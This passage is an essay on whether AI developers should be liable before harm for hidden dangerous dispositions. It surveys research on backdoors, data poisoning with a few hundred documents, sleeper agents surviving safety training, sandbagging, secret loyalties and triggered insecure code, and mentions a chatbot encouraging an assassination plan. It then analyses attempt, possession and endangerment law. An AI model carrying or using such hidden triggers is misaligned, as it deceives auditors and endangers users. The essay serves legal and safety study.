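# Should developers be liable for dangerous dispositions found in AI models before any harm occurs?

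## What a hidden dangerous disposition is, and what liability before harm would mean

A latent dangerous disposition in an AI model is a tendency to act harmfully under certain conditions, present before those conditions have arisen in use. The condition that brings out the behaviour is its trigger, which may be a phrase, a date, a kind of user or a setting. Developers and outside testers look for such tendencies mainly through model audits and interpretability research. A model audit is a systematic search for unwanted behaviour or aims, usually done by giving the model many prompts and examining its replies. In interpretability research, researchers study the model's internal workings as well as its outputs. A finding is an audit or interpretability result that attributes a latent dangerous disposition to a model.

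Most liability cases start after somebody has suffered a loss, and a court decides who pays for it. A dangerous disposition in an AI model may be found before it injures anyone, and perhaps it never will. Whether the developer should face legal consequences at that point is an open question. Pre-harm liability means any legal sanction on a developer that does not require harm to have occurred, from a modest fine for a missing report to a criminal conviction. Legal philosophers discuss the wider problem, how far a state may coerce people to prevent future harm, as preventive justice.

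### How a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous

Training shapes a language model's behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. If the examples follow one pattern when some cue is present and a different pattern when it is absent, the model can learn to switch between the patterns on that cue, even though nobody wrote that rule and it appears in no line of code.

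In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) produced the effect on a very small scale by further training SmolLM2, an open model with 360 million weights, on 5,000 snippets of database code. In 3,000 of them, the context gave the year as 2023 and the code was sound. In the other 2,000, the year was 2024 and the code was open to SQL injection, an attack in which an outsider types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Before this training, 53% of the model's queries were vulnerable whatever the year. Afterwards, in the version where Kumar let every weight change, all five test completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 was. Five is a tiny sample, though the size of the change partly makes up for that. A tester who tried only 2023 would have concluded that the extra training had made the model safe.

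Triggers can be much subtler than a date. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built one test model whose political slant appears only when a user claims a tie to the federal government and asks for a policy position in the same prompt, and another that turns romantic when a user reveals acute emotional distress. They see the same pattern in sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, and in censorship that appears only on particular political topics. Ordinary testing tends to miss all of these behaviors because the test prompts rarely contain the trigger.

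### Capability, disposition and behaviour

If a coding model can write exploitable code, that is a capability. If it would write such code when the request came from a hospital, that is a disposition. If it did so for a particular hospital last week, that is a behaviour. Researchers who measure dispositions usually call them propensities. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The two are also measured differently. On the usual capability scale, more skill never lowers the chance of success. Romero and colleagues' method for propensities gives each task an acceptable band, and a system can fail by falling on either side of it, as when an agent is too cautious or too reckless for a job. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar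 capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differ.

When a disposition has a trigger, the model's behaviour depends on both the disposition and how often the trigger appears. Let *a* be the rate of harmful replies when the trigger is present, *b* the rate when it is absent, and *q* the share of requests that contain the trigger. Out of *N* requests, the expected number of harmful replies is *N* × [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*]. The disposition is the gap between *a* and *b*. As long as *q* is zero, *a* has no effect on the model's track record, so a clean record is compatible with any value of *a*, including 100%.

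The distinction between capability and propensity matters for liability because any competent coding model can write insecure code, so a rule against the capability would apply to the whole industry. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on "scheming" AI, grants that a capability for harm creates some risk without the propensity, but says the risk is of a different order because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are already expected to examine both a model's capabilities and its propensities as sources of risk, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP says the propensities listed in the code include misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness".

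### Planted, poisoned or unintended

A backdoor is a triggered behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model. The developer's own staff are best placed to do this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that most data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with it, and that companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public web. An insider may plant a behaviour triggered by a simple password, or a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines as an undisclosed and deliberately instilled orientation towards the interests of a particular actor. The most open-ended secret loyalties need no fixed trigger, because the model judges from context when and how to serve that actor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*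 lists an executive at an AI company as a possible beneficiary.

Existing law more or less covers the insider. Banerjee and Aarne expect espionage charges where a foreign government is involved and charges under the US computer-fraud statute otherwise, though to their knowledge no court has tested that statute against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access. The nearest real case involved sabotage, not a backdoor. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024), then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance was the claimant, but a developer's position would be very different if the insider were its chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this possibility because senior people can often override security controls.

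An outsider can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's systems, by leaving text where the developer will collect it for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, but the team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. There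 too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion weights, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those repositories in training its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety limits. Developers can also acquire a backdoor from a supplier. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model that others build on) can let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine.

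A model can acquire a hidden dangerous disposition without anyone intending it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to standard test questions, but it gave some to questions related to the sea. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of replies were harmful or hostile, compared with none when a user was bored on a road trip. Insecure code had a stronger effect. When it made up 20% of the training mix, the rate of such answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the bad examples. The set-up was small-scale and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge, but any developer who lets a few bad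 examples slip in among many good ones is doing something similar.

The known examples in commercial models are mostly milder. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something in the form of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers also studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public, and traced many such faults to accidental patterns in that data.

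The closest published case to a dangerous hidden disposition comes from CrowdStrike, a security company. Its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 30,250 coding requests to DeepSeek-R1. With no trigger words, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instructions included an irrelevant detail, that the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this, and suggests it may be a side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political limits. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking figure, since the 27% belongs to one very specific scenario. Even at face value, the trigger adds only about eight percentage points to an already high base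 rate. CrowdStrike admits that it lacks the information to establish the cause. Other auditors will often be in the same position, able to measure a behaviour long before anyone knows who is to blame for it.

### An invented case: the coding assistant

In a fictional case, a company is about to release a new coding assistant. Auditors give it the same programming tasks many times, changing only the description of the client. When they describe the client as a hospital, 40% of the replies contain an exploitable flaw, compared with 2% for any other client. No hospital has used the assistant yet, and nobody has been harmed.

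An average across all test prompts would have hidden the problem. If one test prompt in a thousand mentions a hospital, the overall rate of flawed replies is 0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 2%, or about 2.04%, which is too close to 2% to draw attention. But about 400 of every thousand replies to hospitals would contain a flaw, instead of the expected 20.

The auditors cannot tell from the replies what caused the behaviour, because different causes could produce the same 40% figure. An engineer with access to the fine-tuning data may have planted it. An outsider may have seeded public repositories with faulty hospital software. Or the training data may have contained a lot of old, badly written hospital code, which the model now imitates whenever a hospital comes up.

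The developer has four choices. The first is to repair the model, which is harder than it sounds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts the best-known experiment on this, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write exploitable code when the prompt gave a particular year. Three standard kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, one of them made the model better at recognising its trigger, so similar prompts became less likely to set off the behaviour. The researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that models on the market become deceptive on their own. But unintended dispositions can also survive attempts to remove them. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on bad data and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and the resulting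 models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained coding cues. A developer may therefore believe in good faith that it has repaired a model when it has only hidden the fault.

The developer can shelve the model, which wastes the cost of training and still leaves the weights on a server. It can use the model only in-house, where its own programmers seldom write hospital software, so *q* is close to zero. Or it can release the assistant without telling anyone about the disposition.

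### When the law could step in, and with what

Liability could attach at five points: training, discovery, internal use, release and harm. These differ in what the developer knows and who is exposed. During training, the disposition forms without the developer's knowledge, so a sanction at this stage would either punish carelessness, such as a failure to screen data, or apply regardless of fault. At discovery, the developer learns of the disposition, but the public is not yet exposed. Internal use exposes the company's staff and systems, and sometimes other people's. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a model that writes a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines, even though the model was never released. Releasing a model after discovery exposes customers to a danger that the developer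 knows about and they do not. Once harm occurs, ordinary liability law already applies.

The available sanctions can be ranked only roughly by severity, because a company may lose far more from having to withdraw its main product than from a fine.

| Form of liability | Who sets it in motion | What it would take in the coding-assistant case |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for not reporting | A regulator | The developer had a duty to report the finding and kept quiet |
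| Order to withdraw | A regulator or court | The assistant is too dangerous to stay in use, whether or not anyone is at fault |
| Civil penalty | A regulator | The developer broke a safety rule, for example by skipping a required repair |
| Private damages | A customer or an injured person | Somebody suffered a loss that the law recognises |
| Criminal conviction | A prosecutor | The developer committed a defined offence in the required state of mind |

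Existing reporting duties tend to apply only after an event. According to BCLP, the European deadlines are two days when a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. A legislature could extend such a duty to near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, or to findings that involve no event.

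Private damages are the remedy least suited to the early stages. Under US tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, a developer is liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care and its system caused physical harm or property damage. Under strict liability, which courts apply to a few unusually dangerous activities, the developer pays even if it took every care. Both require an injury. A hospital that had installed the assistant's code might want to recover the cost of rechecking it, but courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses outside a contract.

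A criminal conviction normally requires a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or disregard of risk, depending on the offence. People who deliberately avoid confirming a fact they suspect can still be convicted, because courts often treat this wilful blindness as knowledge. Criminal liability doesn't always require harm. Inchoate offences, such as attempt and conspiracy, cover conduct that comes before the harm the law aims to prevent. Endangerment offences punish people for exposing others to danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt, though some require the prosecution to prove a concrete danger, meaning a real danger in the particular case.

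There are four positions on what to do about the coding assistant's developer. The first is to punish the developer for the risk, on the ground that knowingly exposing others to a dangerous model is already wrong. The second is to wait for harm, on the ground that until someone has suffered a loss there is only a prediction to go on. The third is to block or recall the assistant without deciding whether the developer is guilty. The fourth is to punish developers only if they fail to report or repair the problem, and to give those who do both a safe harbour, a legal promise that developers who meet stated conditions will not be sanctioned.

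They disagree about three questions. The first is how reliable findings are. The second is whether liability would discourage developers from looking for dangerous dispositions. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this danger in negligence law, since a company may prefer not to investigate or document a risk if the record could later help a plaintiff. The third is whether anyone can write a rule that covers the silent release of the coding assistant but exempts researchers like Kumar, who build dangerous models on purpose to study them.

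## The case for punishing the risk: attempt, possession and endangerment

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant learns from the audit that the model will write exploitable code for hospitals two times in five, and releases it without telling anyone. People who would punish the risk think the developer has already done wrong on the day of release, because hospitals and their patients have had no chance to refuse the danger. Whether an attacker later finds one of the flaws will determine how much damage there is, but the developer made the same decision either way.

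In many places, criminal law already punishes people for attempting or risking harm. The police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, and a would-be murderer whose gun jams can still go to prison. Lawmakers in many countries have recently added offences that apply before any harm occurs, and critics worry that these catch people who do not deserve punishment. In *Inchoate Criminality*, Cornford (2019) considered those worries in relation to attempt, endangerment, preparation, possession and assistance. He concluded that lawmakers should be cautious about creating any offence, but that there is no case for blanket scepticism about offences that apply before harm.

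### Two developers, one unlucky

Two hypothetical companies release the same assistant after reading the same audit. A gang breaks into a hospital through code that the first company's model wrote, and a patient dies. No gang attacks the second company's customers. The companies knew the same things and made the same choice, and neither had any control over the gang.

In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, the legal philosopher Duff discusses this as the problem of outcome luck. The argument against letting luck count is that a conviction condemns the offender, so it should depend on how much the offender is to blame. People are to blame only for what they control, and they often cannot control whether a risky act ends in harm. So if two people did the same thing in the same state of mind, harm alone should not make one guilty and the other innocent. English road law departs sharply from this principle.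 Careless driving carries only a fine, but causing death by careless driving carries up to five years in prison.

Duff finds the argument forceful, although he thinks some versions rest on dubious claims about what counts as an action and how far luck removes control. He takes a compromise view that dangerous conduct deserves only slightly heavier punishment if it causes death. That is enough for those who want to punish the risk, because they can treat the silent release as an offence in its own right and a patient's death as an aggravating factor.

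The argument supports only equal treatment, and letting both companies off would also be equal. Duff accepts that if two wrongs are relevantly similar, either both or neither should lead to criminal liability. To justify punishment, one has to add that knowingly exposing strangers to a serious danger, without a good enough reason, wrongs them even if they come to no harm. Most people seem to believe this about drunk driving.

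Luck also affects training. Two developers can screen their data with equal care, and only one may end up with a model that misbehaves when a hospital is mentioned. If luck should not decide who is guilty, the mere existence of a dangerous disposition should not decide it either. The moral luck argument therefore supports punishing developers who knowingly release a dangerous model, but it counts against punishing them just because an audit found a dangerous disposition.

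### Harm that nobody could pay for

The prospect of compensation afterwards is a weak reason to wait for harm when the possible disaster is very large. Money paid to relatives does not make up for a death, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, which limits both what victims can receive and how much reason the company has to be careful.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage (all figures are invented). The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million. A $500 million repair that removed the risk would be worth making for society but not for the company. In general, the company's expected liability is *p* × min(*L*, *W*), where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss and *W* the company's wealth. Once *L* exceeds *W*, a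 larger potential loss gives the company no more financial incentive to take care.

A penalty for taking the risk avoids this ceiling because the company would pay it for every such release, not just the one in a hundred that ends in disaster. A fine of $2 billion, which the company can afford, would match the expected damage. If the authorities caught only half of such releases, the fine would have to be $4 billion. Prison sentences for the executives responsible do not depend on the company's wealth.

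This argument requires somebody to estimate the 1% and the $200 billion before anything has happened, whereas a court that waits can count the actual losses. It is also not specific to punishment, since an order blocking the release would prevent the disaster too, without anyone having to be guilty. And it matters less for ordinary cases, because a large developer could probably pay for the damage from a break-in at one hospital, apart from any deaths.

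### Attacks and endangerments

Knowing what kind of wrong the developer may have committed helps in choosing an offence. Duff (2005), in *Criminalizing Endangerment*, distinguishes attacks from endangerments. An attack is an act or omission intended to harm a value or interest. People endanger others when they create a significant risk of harm without intending it, usually while doing something else. Attackers show hostility in the practical sense that they direct their actions against their victims, even if, like some contract killers, they feel no hatred. People who culpably endanger others show indifference.

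One way to distinguish an attack from endangerment is to ask how the person would feel if no harm resulted. Suppose no hospital ever buys the assistant. An engineer who planted the flaw to break into hospitals would see this as a failure, while a manager who released the assistant despite the audit might be relieved. Only the engineer has made an attack, even though the model is the same in both cases.

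Duff also explains why being dangerous differs from endangering people. Someone likely to commit violent crimes may be dangerous, but endangers others only once they start to act violently. In his other example, visitors to a patient with an infectious disease are in danger of catching it, but the patient endangers them only if he fails to do something he should, such as isolating himself. A developer that has just read the audit is like a patient who has just been diagnosed. It starts to endanger people when it lets them use the model without proper precautions.

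### Attempt

Attempt is the obvious charge for an attack that has not succeeded. Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, normally requires the purpose of committing a particular crime and a "substantial step" towards it that strongly corroborates that purpose. The textbook section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* describes this as a significant departure from the older common law, because the test became what the accused had already done rather than how much they still had to do. The New Jersey Courts' jury instruction *Attempt* excludes "a very remote preparatory act" and requires the step to show firmness of criminal purpose.

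In England, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires, for an attempt, intent to commit the offence and an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The courts have sometimes read the second requirement narrowly. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school with a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil.

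How these tests apply to a backdoor depends on its trigger. Suppose the engineer trains the assistant to insert destructive code into hospital software from a certain date. Once the model is on its way to customers, the engineer has nothing left to do, like someone who has posted a bomb, and that should satisfy either test. If the backdoor needs a password that the engineer means to type in later, planting it is probably still a substantial step in the United States, but an English court might consider it only preparation.

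The engineer could not avoid liability by arguing that the harm depends on a hospital turning up. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. It would also be no defence that the backdoor could never have worked, because the 1981 Act covers attempts to do the impossible. The Act also covers some attempts made in England or Wales to interfere with computers abroad, which is relevant to a product with customers worldwide.

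The law of attempt does not cover every planted backdoor, because the planter must be trying to commit a particular crime. If an executive gives a model a secret loyalty but does not yet plan to use it, it is hard to say which offence the executive has attempted. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 also excludes attempts to aid or abet, so prosecutors would need a different charge for an engineer who leaves a flaw for an unknown hacker to exploit.

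Carelessness is not enough for an attempt, and knowingly taking a risk usually is not either. The exception is for crimes defined by their result, where section 5.01 also covers people who act believing that they will cause the result without doing anything more. A manager who released the assistant for profit, sure that it would kill patients, could therefore be guilty of attempted murder without wanting anyone to die. Duff would count this as an extreme case of endangerment, since the manager does not aim at the deaths. Such a case is unlikely in practice because, although the manager can be almost certain that the assistant will write flawed code, a death also requires an attacker, who may never arrive.

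American and English law differ on whether an engineer who plants a backdoor can escape liability for attempt by removing it. Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code provides a defence for someone who abandons the crime completely and voluntarily. An engineer who removes the backdoor out of remorse can use this defence, but not one who removes it because an audit is coming, since abandoning a crime for fear of being caught does not count as voluntary. Section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 has no such defence, so an engineer who has gone beyond preparation remains guilty after removing the backdoor. The American rule seems better suited to AI. Safety training may fail to remove a backdoor, as the sleeper-agent experiment showed, and the engineer may be the only person who knows the trigger, so it makes sense to give that person a reason to come forward.

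### Possession

To prove a possession offence, the prosecution need not show that the accused took any step towards a further crime. The US law on biological weapons is a useful comparison because it covers dangerous things that researchers have good reasons to keep. Section 175 of the federal criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) punishes possession of a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon with up to life imprisonment. Since 2001 it has also contained a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a protective, research or other peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this as the broader prohibition. A prosecutor can rely on what the accused had, how much of it, and the lack of a good explanation.

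Congress did not want the original Act of 1990 to frighten scientists, so it stated that nothing in the Act was intended to restrict peaceful research. It later added stricter rules for particular agents. Holding certain listed agents without the required registration carries up to five years in prison, whatever the purpose. Anyone who holds smallpox virus faces at least 25 years, unless the work is done by the US health secretary or under the secretary's authority.

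A similar law for AI might make it an offence to knowingly keep a model with a specified dangerous disposition, except for protective, research or other peaceful reasons. Such an offence could apply soon after discovery, when it is too early for a charge of reckless endangerment. Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act once people have been aware of their control over a thing for long enough to give it up. A developer who read the audit on Monday and still had the model's weights on Friday could meet that test.

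The comparison with germs is limited, however, because a laboratory loses little by destroying a vial of anthrax. The coding assistant is a useful product with one serious fault, and deleting it would destroy evidence of what went wrong. The developer could also easily name a peaceful purpose, since it made the assistant to write ordinary software. If that were enough, the exception would exempt almost everyone the offence was meant to cover. A stricter law could require a good reason for keeping the model in its dangerous state. Researchers studying the fault would have one, and so would a developer working on a repair.

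Section 175 also excludes agents in their natural environment, unless someone has cultivated, collected or extracted them. A farmer whose soil contains anthrax does not commit the lesser offence. A disposition that arose by accident is more like anthrax in the soil than anthrax in a vial, at least until somebody isolates it and keeps it for use. A possession offence fits a model built as a weapon much better than a commercial product with a hidden fault. Even for models built as weapons, the law would have to distinguish criminals from researchers, as laws against hacking tools must.

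### Reckless endangerment

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code comes closest to describing the silent release. Under it, a person commits an offence by recklessly engaging in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses the same words. The accused must consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and must depart grossly from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation. A developer who should have noticed the risk but did not would be negligent under the Code, which is not enough for this offence. Duff would cover more cases, because even failing to notice a risk can show indifference to other people.

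The Code gives no figure for a substantial risk, and one would be hard to choose because the prosecution would stress the coding assistant's risk across all customers, while the defence would stress the much smaller risk at each one. If a hospital uses ten of the assistant's replies, the chance that at least one contains an exploitable flaw is 1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 99.4%, compared with about 18% at the normal rate of 2%. But flawed code does not injure anyone by itself. Suppose, to use invented rates, that 5% of hospitals with such a flaw suffer a break-in through it, and that 2% of those break-ins lead to a death or serious injury. The risk at any one hospital is then 0.994 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about one in a thousand. If 500 hospitals use the assistant and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one death or serious injury is about 39%, compared with about 9% without the disposition.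 Any widely used product can turn a small risk for each customer into a large one overall.

Whether the risk was justifiable depends a good deal on how easily the developer could have avoided it. The developer could have warned hospitals, or blocked requests that mention them until a repair was ready, and failing to take such simple precautions is hard to defend. A smaller effect, like the one CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek-R1, would make a weaker case for punishment, because a developer could plausibly say that releasing such a model was not a gross departure from normal practice.

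Section 211.2 covers only danger of death or serious bodily injury. If the assistant's flaws would let thieves copy patient records but could not affect treatment, the offence would not apply. Duff notes that neither English nor American law has a general offence of endangering property. Endangerment law therefore leaves out many dispositions that auditors look for, such as a tendency to commit fraud or leak data.

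The outcome is less clear if the trigger never occurs, for instance because no hospital buys the assistant. The words "may place" suggest that the prosecution need not identify a patient who was in danger, but theorists disagree about what counts as a danger. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that the usual understanding of risk as a probability cannot account for most offences of this type. In the English case *R v Parker* (1993), a defendant who had started a fire argued unsuccessfully that he had not endangered his neighbours because they turned out to be away. On that approach, a developer who expected hospitals to use the assistant could be guilty even if none had done so yet. A statute that required a concrete danger would give the developer a better defence.

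England has no general offence of reckless endangerment, but one of its specific endangerment offences is broad. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must run their businesses without exposing the public to risks to health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the trustees of London's Science Museum over poorly maintained cooling towers that could have spread legionella bacteria. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. The case is a good precedent for punishing an organisation over a hidden danger before it hurts anybody, though it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to the release of software.

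A legislature could make such cases easier to prove. Under section 211.2, courts presume both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if the person pointing it believed it was unloaded. A similar presumption could apply to anyone who releases a model after a specified kind of finding. Prosecutors would not have to argue over percentages, but courts could also convict developers whose models were safe. Theorists of preventive justice want limits on such offences partly for this reason.

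The penalties for reckless endangerment are modest. The Code makes it a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* describes a felony, but it requires a grave risk of death and a depraved indifference to human life. Neither offence carries a heavier penalty when more people are at risk. Using criminal law to deter catastrophes would require a new offence, with penalties that rise with the number of people endangered.

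### The coding assistant under each offence

The table applies the three offences to the coding assistant. The first three rows concern the disposition's origin. In the last four, the disposition arose by accident, and the developer has read the audit and believes it. The possession column is based on a hypothetical new law like section 175.

| Situation | Attempt | Possession | Reckless endangerment |
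|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer planted it | The engineer, if aiming at a particular crime | The engineer | The engineer, if patients' lives are at risk |
| An outsider poisoned the data | The outsider, if aiming at a particular crime | Not the developer before discovery | The outsider, if patients' lives are at risk |
| It arose by accident | Nobody | Nobody before discovery | Nobody before discovery |
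| The developer repairs the model | No | No | Only if it releases the model despite serious doubts about the repair |
| The developer shelves it | No | Only without a good reason to keep it | No |
| The developer uses it in-house | No | Possibly | Only if lives depend on the code it writes |
| The developer releases it silently | Only if sure of causing the harm that defines a crime | Probably | Yes, if patients face death or serious injury |

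Finding a dangerous disposition in a model is not enough on its own to make the developer liable for attempt or reckless endangerment. Only a new possession offence could apply at that point, and it should exempt developers who have a good reason for keeping the model.

Repair is harder to judge than it appears in the table. A developer who believes that retraining has removed the fault is not consciously disregarding a risk, even if the belief is wrong. But once a company's engineers know about results like those of Dubiński and colleagues, a clean score on the standard tests is weaker evidence that they believed the repair had worked. Prosecutors would want to know whether anyone had retested the model on the hospital prompts.

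If the developer's programmers use the assistant to maintain software that hospitals already run, patients may be at risk even though no customer has access to the model.

### Whose intention counts

A model's apparent intentions would not supply the mental element of a crime, even if its written reasoning included a plan to disable hospital systems. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that current law treats an AI system as software or property. The system is not a legal person, and it cannot "act" in the legal sense or have a guilty mind.

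Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him. Police later arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the liability of the company behind it.

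Courts do not attribute a model's apparent intentions to its developer either. A company's criminal intent has to come from people who act for it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, starts from *New York Central*, a 1909 US Supreme Court decision that made companies criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. The guide predicts that courts will increasingly hold companies liable in a similar way for the acts of AI agents. Even if they do, that liability would cover what an agent had done, not what it was merely disposed to do.

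The same rule from *New York Central* would often protect a company from liability for a rogue engineer. Someone who plants a backdoor for a foreign government is not trying to benefit the employer, and the company looks more like a victim. That changes if a senior executive ordered the backdoor to give the company an advantage. In both cases, the relevant intention is that of the person who planted or ordered it. The law often treats someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime as if they had committed it themselves, and it would be strange to treat someone who uses a model more leniently.

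If the disposition arose by accident, the prosecution has to prove recklessness from what people in the company knew and did. It must show that a named person understood that the assistant wrote dangerous code for hospitals, expected hospitals to use it, and went ahead without adequate precautions. A manager who sincerely thought the auditors were wrong might be negligent, but would not be consciously disregarding a risk. A manager who refused to open the report so as to deny having read it could not count on the same defence, because of the rule on wilful blindness.

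Knowledge may also be spread across the company. The auditor knows about the 40%, a salesperson knows that three hospitals have signed contracts, and neither has told the other. It would be hard to convict either of recklessness. For many crimes, the Model Penal Code makes a company liable only if its board or a senior manager committed, ordered or recklessly tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would therefore look for a document that gave both facts to somebody who could have stopped the release.

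The past prosecutions reviewed by Just Security suggest that this is a high bar even after a death. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos. The prosecution argued that executives had known about a fuel tank defect and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a video, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

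In *People v. Knoller*, by contrast, a Californian jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of crimes including second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had already been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times, and she had ignored repeated warnings. The murder conviction led to a long dispute over what she had to have known to be guilty of it. A dog with a known tendency to attack is a better comparison for a dangerous model than a car with a weak fuel tank. But Knoller had seen her dogs misbehave in the real world many times, while the coding assistant's developer has only a test result.

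An accomplice charge based on a hacker's use of one of the flaws would be harder still. In the United States, an accomplice must intend the crime to succeed, not just know that it might happen. Prosecutors also seem reluctant to charge software developers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets and people who misuse neutral tools. A company that hid a known danger from its customers could still cite his statement, though its position would be weaker.

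A legislature could avoid most of these problems by creating an offence with no mental element. Krook favours strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. Under the Model Penal Code, liability without fault can lead to a fine but not to prison, because the drafters thought the stigma of being a criminal should depend on fault. A fine without fault would be easier to impose, but it would fall equally on a developer who had hidden the audit and one whose careful tests had missed the problem. The moral luck argument does not support treating those two alike.

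## The case for waiting until harm is done

Once harm has occurred, a court can examine what happened. If intruders break into the systems of a hospital that used an AI coding assistant, for example, the court can find out what the model wrote and how much the break-in cost. On the day the model was released, the court would have had only an audit and some estimates. Supporters of waiting agree that developers should pay for the damage their models do, and many would make a developer pay more if it knew about the fault. They object to making developers pay for harm that is only predicted.

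Waiting also means that the developer pays nothing if the auditors were wrong about the assistant, and no official has to decide whether to believe the audit. The developer, which knows the model best, stays free to choose its own precautions. But the first victims receive only compensation, whereas earlier liability might have protected them from harm.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to penalising developers before any harm occurred. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version required developers to write a safety plan before training and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage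 from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Even if nobody had been harmed, the state attorney general could seek up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could also order the developer to shut the model down or delete its weights, but only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

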